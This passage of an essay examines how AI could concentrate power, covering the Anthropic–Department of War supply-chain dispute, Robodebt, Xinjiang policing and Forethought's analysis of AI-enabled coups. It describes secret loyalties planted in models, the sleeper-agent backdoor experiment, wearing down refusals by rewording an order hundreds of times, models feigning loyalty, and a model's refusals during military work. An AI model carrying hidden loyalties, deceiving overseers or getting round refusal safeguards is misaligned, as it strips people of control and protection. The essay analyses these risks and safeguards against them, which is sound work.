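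*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains why the court upheld Hegseth's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that the decision only had to be reasonable, and that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by another firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that Anthropic had since dealt with the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude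 after delivering it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, when the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

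The department has real power over Anthropic but has not made it change its terms. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford the loss because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might well have given in. The California judge found that the department had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and the purpose of such an example is to change what other companies do. One company's refusal also cannot prevent surveillance if the government can buy a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI soon offered the department its own model, according to Common Dreams.

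### Weizenbaum on institutions

The computers in Xinjiang, Australia and Amazon's warehouses mostly matched records, counted seconds and did arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand. The results mattered because police, a welfare agency and an employer already had authority over the people concerned, or could use force against them. The cases support Wiener's warning about people using machines that are helpless by themselves. They are also evidence against argument B's assumption that greater control requires greater intelligence. A much cleverer system for calculating welfare debts might have done less harm, because it might have detected that the student had lost her job.

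Joseph Weizenbaum thought computers usually helped states and firms control people. The Guardian's *‘A certain danger lurks there’* (2023) describes his view that the computer revolution was a counter-revolution that strengthened repressive institutions instead of overturning them. He had taken part in it himself in the early 1960s, when he worked for General Electric on a computer that processed cheques for Bank of America and another that launched missiles for the US Navy.

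In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum agreed with the common claim that computers had arrived just in time, when banks, armies and government offices had more work than clerks could handle. He thought that without computers, some of these institutions would have had to change or collapse. Neighbourhoods might have run their own welfare services, for instance, with people judging their neighbours' needs for themselves. Governments instead used computers to automate the existing system and run it from the centre.

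Robodebt fits this description closely, and so does the police platform in Xinjiang, which revived failing controls. But nobody knows what would have happened without computers. A government that ran short of clerks might have hired more, or cut benefits. Neighbours who decide each other's claims can also be petty and prejudiced, and a claimant whom the local committee dislikes may prefer a distant office that doesn't know her. Weizenbaum was probably right that computers saved many institutions from having to change, but those changes might not have been good.

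His account also leaves out how people have used some institutions to restrain others. Courts, journalists and inquiries ended Robodebt and the Dutch benefit scandal, and regulators placed some limits on what warehouses could measure. Computers made part of this easier. An official who treats claimants unfairly one at a time may leave no clear pattern, but Robodebt applied the same formula to everyone, so a single court case could show that hundreds of thousands of debts were invalid. The agency could then use its records to work out whom to repay.

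These successes give too favourable an impression, though, because people hear only about the abuses that somebody uncovered. The reversals also came late, after many Australians had spent years repaying debts they did not owe and some Dutch families had lost their homes.

Citizens can use similar tools to watch officials. In 2020 the journalists Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek noticed that a Chinese mapping service had blanked out places in Xinjiang. They checked those places in other companies' satellite photographs and identified more than 260 compounds that appeared to be fortified detention centres. Human Rights Watch learned how the police app worked by taking apart a copy of it. Beraja and colleagues also cite research finding that social media helped protest movements grow in several countries.

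In May 2020 Darnella Frazier, a seventeen-year-old, filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police department's first statement said Floyd died after a "medical incident". Her video contradicted it, and in 2021 a jury convicted the officer of murder. Frazier's phone was about as good as any the police had, but she could not arrest or try the officer. Her video led to a conviction only because prosecutors and a court were willing to act on it. In Xinjiang, the journalists could show the world where the camps were, but no court there would order anyone's release.

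## Do machines free rulers from needing other people?

The police platform in Xinjiang helped choose whom to question, but people still had to visit homes and make the arrests. A government whose machines could also do this work would need far fewer helpers, and so would anyone using such machines to overthrow a government.

### Orders that people refused

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak did not carry out the order. The 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, less than three hours after it began, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

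In March 1920, a naval brigade obeyed orders to march into Berlin, the German government fled, and a right-wing official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. But many civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike shut down trams, water and electricity. Kapp gave up within five days.

Refusal had also helped Kapp at first, because most army commanders refused to defend the government against the brigade. People who are free to refuse orders do not always protect lawful rulers. But Yoon and Kapp both failed because they needed many people's help and did not get it.

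### Seizing power without followers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), runs roughly as follows:

- N1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse.
- N2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all these people.
- N3. Somebody could make such machines loyal to one person or a small group.
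- N4. So a small group could seize power and keep it with hardly any human support.

N1 is close to what La Boétie and Hume thought about obedience. N2 concerns machines far more capable than any that existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. But the plotters would not have to automate a whole army. Forethought's researchers point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

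A coup might not need robots. In one of their scenarios, an army relies on a single AI system for strategic advice, and some officers hack it to tell everyone that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Hume's soldier fires on the crowd because he expects the soldier beside him to fire, so a false report about what other soldiers are doing could be enough to make him go along.

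One of the three risk factors the report describes is that some machines might be openly loyal to a leader. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to demand that military robots obey him. If developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, without making clear which comes first, the robots may obey him when he breaks the law.

Other machines might have hidden loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems. He tells these systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him, that model makes its successor loyal to him too, and eventually the army buys weapons that run on one of these models. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not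 reliably remove this behaviour. But the researchers had planted it openly, as an experiment. Davidson and his co-authors thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to plant such behaviour in a prominent model without colleagues noticing, but this would become easier as the number of colleagues fell.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the best systems for hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy. The report expected rising costs, automated research and government control to concentrate access. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials limiting the strongest models to trusted partners and moving control over AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. He considers the security risks real but fears a concentration of power that entrenches itself. Both concerns are reasonable, because a model that is excellent at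 breaking into computers helps criminals if it is released and helps anyone planning a coup from inside the one office allowed to use it. Forethought recommends a middle course, in which auditors, legislators from all major parties and several parts of government share access and monitor each other's use.

Replacing people with copies of one model also changes the odds of a coup. Suppose a plotter needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not fully independent, but 20 copies of a model that receive the same order will probably all respond the same way. If the model has a 90% chance of accepting the order, the chance that all 20 copies accept is nearly 90%. But a model that reliably refused would deprive the plotter of his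 whole force.

### Engineers, suppliers and rivals

Machines that replace soldiers still need people to supply and repair them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near Lyptsi using only drones and armed ground vehicles. No Ukrainians were on the battlefield, according to Palladium's *War by Other Means* (2026), but soldiers steered the machines from a distance, over connections that an enemy can jam. The magazine predicts that people will move from fighting into maintenance and training, and that political power will move from the public to the firms that make the machines. A ruler would then need fewer people but would depend heavily on those firms.

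In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky makes a similar point about officials, drawing on an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Dictators have usually had to choose between capable subordinates, who may overthrow them, and loyal but incompetent ones. AI seems to offer capable subordinates who never rebel, but engineers have to maintain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether they are doing it honestly. During a revolt, they could let a warning arrive a few hours late. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, which brought down the emperor Nero simply by abandoning him for a rival. Russia's government seems to understand the problem. When IT specialists began leaving the country in 2022, it let them defer military service and subsidised their mortgages.

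Most dictators would also have to rent their machines from abroad. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to run half of its federal government's operations within two years, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate its flagship data centre. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

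This is a strong objection for the next few years, and for most countries. It is weaker against Davidson and his co-authors, who consider machines that can do the engineers' work too. Gunitsky expects the engineers to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, although he says a prominent AI researcher told him otherwise. Even if he is right, depending on fifty engineers is very different from depending on the 200,000 people who visited homes in Xinjiang. The Praetorians could replace an emperor without giving ordinary Romans any say in who came next.

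People may also stop a ruler from using the machines he has. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, observes that a regime that can see what people do still depends on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. China's Zero Trust system searched more than 150 government databases for corrupt officials and flagged 8,700 people. According to Gunitsky, it worked so well that the bureaucrats it monitored pressured local governments, which began withdrawing it in 2019.

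Enforcement takes more staff when software flags too many people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that any predictive system needs a threshold, so a regime has to choose between punishing innocent people and missing real threats. Suppose a city of ten million contains 1,000 plotters, and software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 plotters and about 100,000 other people. With a stricter threshold, the police have fewer people to question but miss more plotters. The authorities in Xinjiang dealt with this by locking up huge numbers of people on weak suspicion, which takes many guards.

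Legitimacy constrains a ruler less once machines do the fighting and the work, because he depends much less on what people think of him. But he first needs legislators, judges and officials to help put the machines in place, and they may not realise what they are agreeing to. An official who would refuse to arrest members of parliament might still sign a contract for software that prioritises the president's instructions, because it looks like an ordinary purchase.

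Several rival groups will probably have such machines, which would make it harder for one group to seize power if the rivals are in the same country. If three companies each supply a third of an army's drones, a hidden loyalty in one company's model gives the plotter only that third. Forethought therefore wants armies to buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers to use models from different AI developers. Rival governments offer less protection, because a foreign army may deter a dictator from invading his neighbours but does little for his own citizens. Rival forces within one country may also fight each other, so a failed coup could become a civil war.

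### Whose judgement a machine follows

Machines could also refuse unlawful orders themselves. But Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone army* reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that one leader might control ten million drones that, unlike human soldiers, cannot refuse such orders. In an essay summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he worries about too few "fingers on the button".

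Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to follow the law, refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties, and alert independent people when someone asks for such help. Outside auditors would search models and their training data for hidden aims. Different teams would control different stages of development, so that no executive could alter a model alone. For military robots, the authors suggest three further measures:

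- The robots might never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave any uprising to human soldiers.
- Different officers could control small groups of robots, or several people could have to approve an order to a large group.
- The robots could have a simple off-switch that does not depend on what they learned in training.

The off-switch would need as much protection as the weapons, because a plotter who controlled it could disable the forces defending the government.

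Refusals also have to be extremely reliable. If a model rejects an unlawful order 99 times in 100, a president could have his staff try 500 wordings. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99%. Yoon could not have asked Kwak 500 times without Kwak telling somebody. Recording every request would make such attempts risky, if somebody outside the president's control read the records. Current systems are sensitive to wording, since even relabelling two moral cases could change models' answers.

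It is often unclear whether an order is lawful. Yoon insisted that he had acted within his constitutional powers, and a robot outside the Assembly would have had only minutes to decide whether he was right. Forethought considers three ways for a machine to interpret an unclear rule and finds a danger in each.

A machine could interpret a rule by following the intentions of whoever wrote it. But the writer may have had intentions that nobody else can find in the text, and would then have great power over everyone. The machine could instead defer to a committee, such as a supreme court, but then the committee could stage a coup. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that announced it now ran the government, while machines trained to obey the court would not. Or the machine could decide for itself which reading is reasonable. Clever plotters might then find a loophole and convince it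 that their reading was.

The paper recommends testing the machines on as many difficult cases as testers can find, including absurd ones, before anyone relies on the machines. That would help, but Kant's regress applies here too. However many cases the testers try, a real crisis will differ from all of them in some way, and the machine will have to judge whether the difference matters.

Refusing unlawful orders therefore requires some judgement, at least enough to recognise a coup. Anyone who accepts argument A, that machines lack wisdom because they only calculate, should find automated armies more alarming. If machines cannot judge, they cannot take Kwak's place when an order has to be refused.

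Even if machines can judge whether to obey an order, their owners may not want them to. The US Department of Defense had a point in its dispute with Anthropic, since a machine that wrongly refuses a lawful order in battle can get people killed. Dividing control among several officers avoids some of this problem because it leaves the judgement with people. But it also makes the machines slower to use, and a government at war may decide that the delay is unacceptable.

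### Losing influence slowly

People could also lose power without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to look after them even if its rulers do not care about them. If machines did the work and taxes on their profits funded the state, this reason would disappear.

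Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Such governments need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

This result could come about without anyone wanting it. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose customers to faster competitors, and a government that relied on human administrators would fear falling behind other governments. People might grow richer while their influence shrank. In the worst case, they could not afford land or energy because machines could put both to more profitable use. The state could pay people an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

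The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found oil. Dependence on taxpayers may matter more for creating a democracy than for keeping one. Pensioners are also a problem for the argument. Most do no paid work and none will be called up to fight, yet governments are very reluctant to upset them because they vote.

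Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the pensioners' votes count only because election officials, judges and soldiers would refuse to help a government that cancelled an election. If machines replaced these people, the votes would lose that protection. This is a good reply, but it makes the slow version of the argument depend on some of the same conditions as a coup. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how votes could lose their value while elections continue. If politicians relied on AI systems to write laws and explain existing ones, the systems could have more influence over the law than either the politicians or the voters.

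*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls before machines can replace everyone, the workers still needed may gain influence as others lose it. In January 2019, when air traffic controllers were working without pay during a government shutdown, a shortage of about ten of them delayed flights in New York. The 35-day shutdown ended the same day, though political pressure had been building for weeks. If AI could do every job except a few like this one, the people in those jobs could bring a country to a halt, though they would not necessarily use that power to benefit everyone else.

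### Companies as slow machines

In December 2017, two science fiction writers argued that people already live with powerful artificial agents that lack wisdom. Charles Stross, in a talk in Leipzig, called corporations old, slow AI. Ted Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang said this machine lacks insight, which he defined as the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He thought companies that pursue growth at any cost lack it too.

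The comparison is good in some respects. Wiener had already counted corporations as machines, and tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public opinion to keep selling a product that killed their customers. Many of their employees were presumably sensible people, but the companies' decisions did not depend on anyone asking whether cigarettes were worth selling.

Chiang also suggested that technology executives fear superintelligence because they imagine it behaving like their own companies. This may explain some of their fear, but it does not make the fear unreasonable. Knowing how their companies behave may help them recognize a real danger.

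A company consists of people, who can refuse orders or tell outsiders what it is doing. In 1996, for example, Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, said on American television that the company manipulated the effect of nicotine in its cigarettes. A company also works at human speed, cannot copy its best employee a thousand times, and exists only because the law recognises it. People have survived several centuries of companies partly for these reasons, so this is poor evidence that they would be safe from a machine with a company's aims but no employees.

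The comparison can also excuse the people in charge. Ministers and officials chose Robodebt and kept it running, even though it looked like the work of a mindless machine.

### What misuse shows about machines

Argument C is that people can control others with machines that are neither wise nor independent. The evidence for it is Robodebt and the police platform in Xinjiang. The argument is valid, and the Xinjiang case alone establishes its conclusion.

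Argument C leaves open whether a more capable machine could take control for its own ends. It therefore does not support the further conclusion, which many people draw, that the danger comes from people and that fears about machines taking control are a distraction. Similarly, the fact that people crossed oceans for thousands of years without engines does not show that engines cannot drive ships.

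People's misuse of machines could make such a takeover easier. A dictator who replaces his soldiers, police and tax collectors with machines gives the machines much of the force, authority and resources they might otherwise lack, and dismisses the people who might have stopped them. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed with machines that only pretended to be loyal, and that those machines might later take power from the plotters. In 1950, Wiener could call governing machines helpless by themselves because people still did everything the machines could not.

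Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI systems acting on their own will overthrow governments by force. But he thinks poorly controlled AI, especially in armies, is already a serious threat, and that many of the remedies would reduce both dangers. Keeping people in military command, for example, makes it harder for either an AI system or a general to turn against the government.

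Argument C is a stronger objection to another common claim, that machines' lack of wisdom hardly matters because humans have wisdom and decide how to use machines. A wise person restrains a machine only if its owner has to listen to her or if nothing can happen without her help. The government lawyers who objected to Robodebt showed some wisdom, but ministers and senior officials ignored them.

Kwak was in that position in Seoul because Yoon needed him to give the order to the soldiers outside the Assembly. If those soldiers had been robots that took orders directly from the president, Yoon would have had no reason to telephone him.
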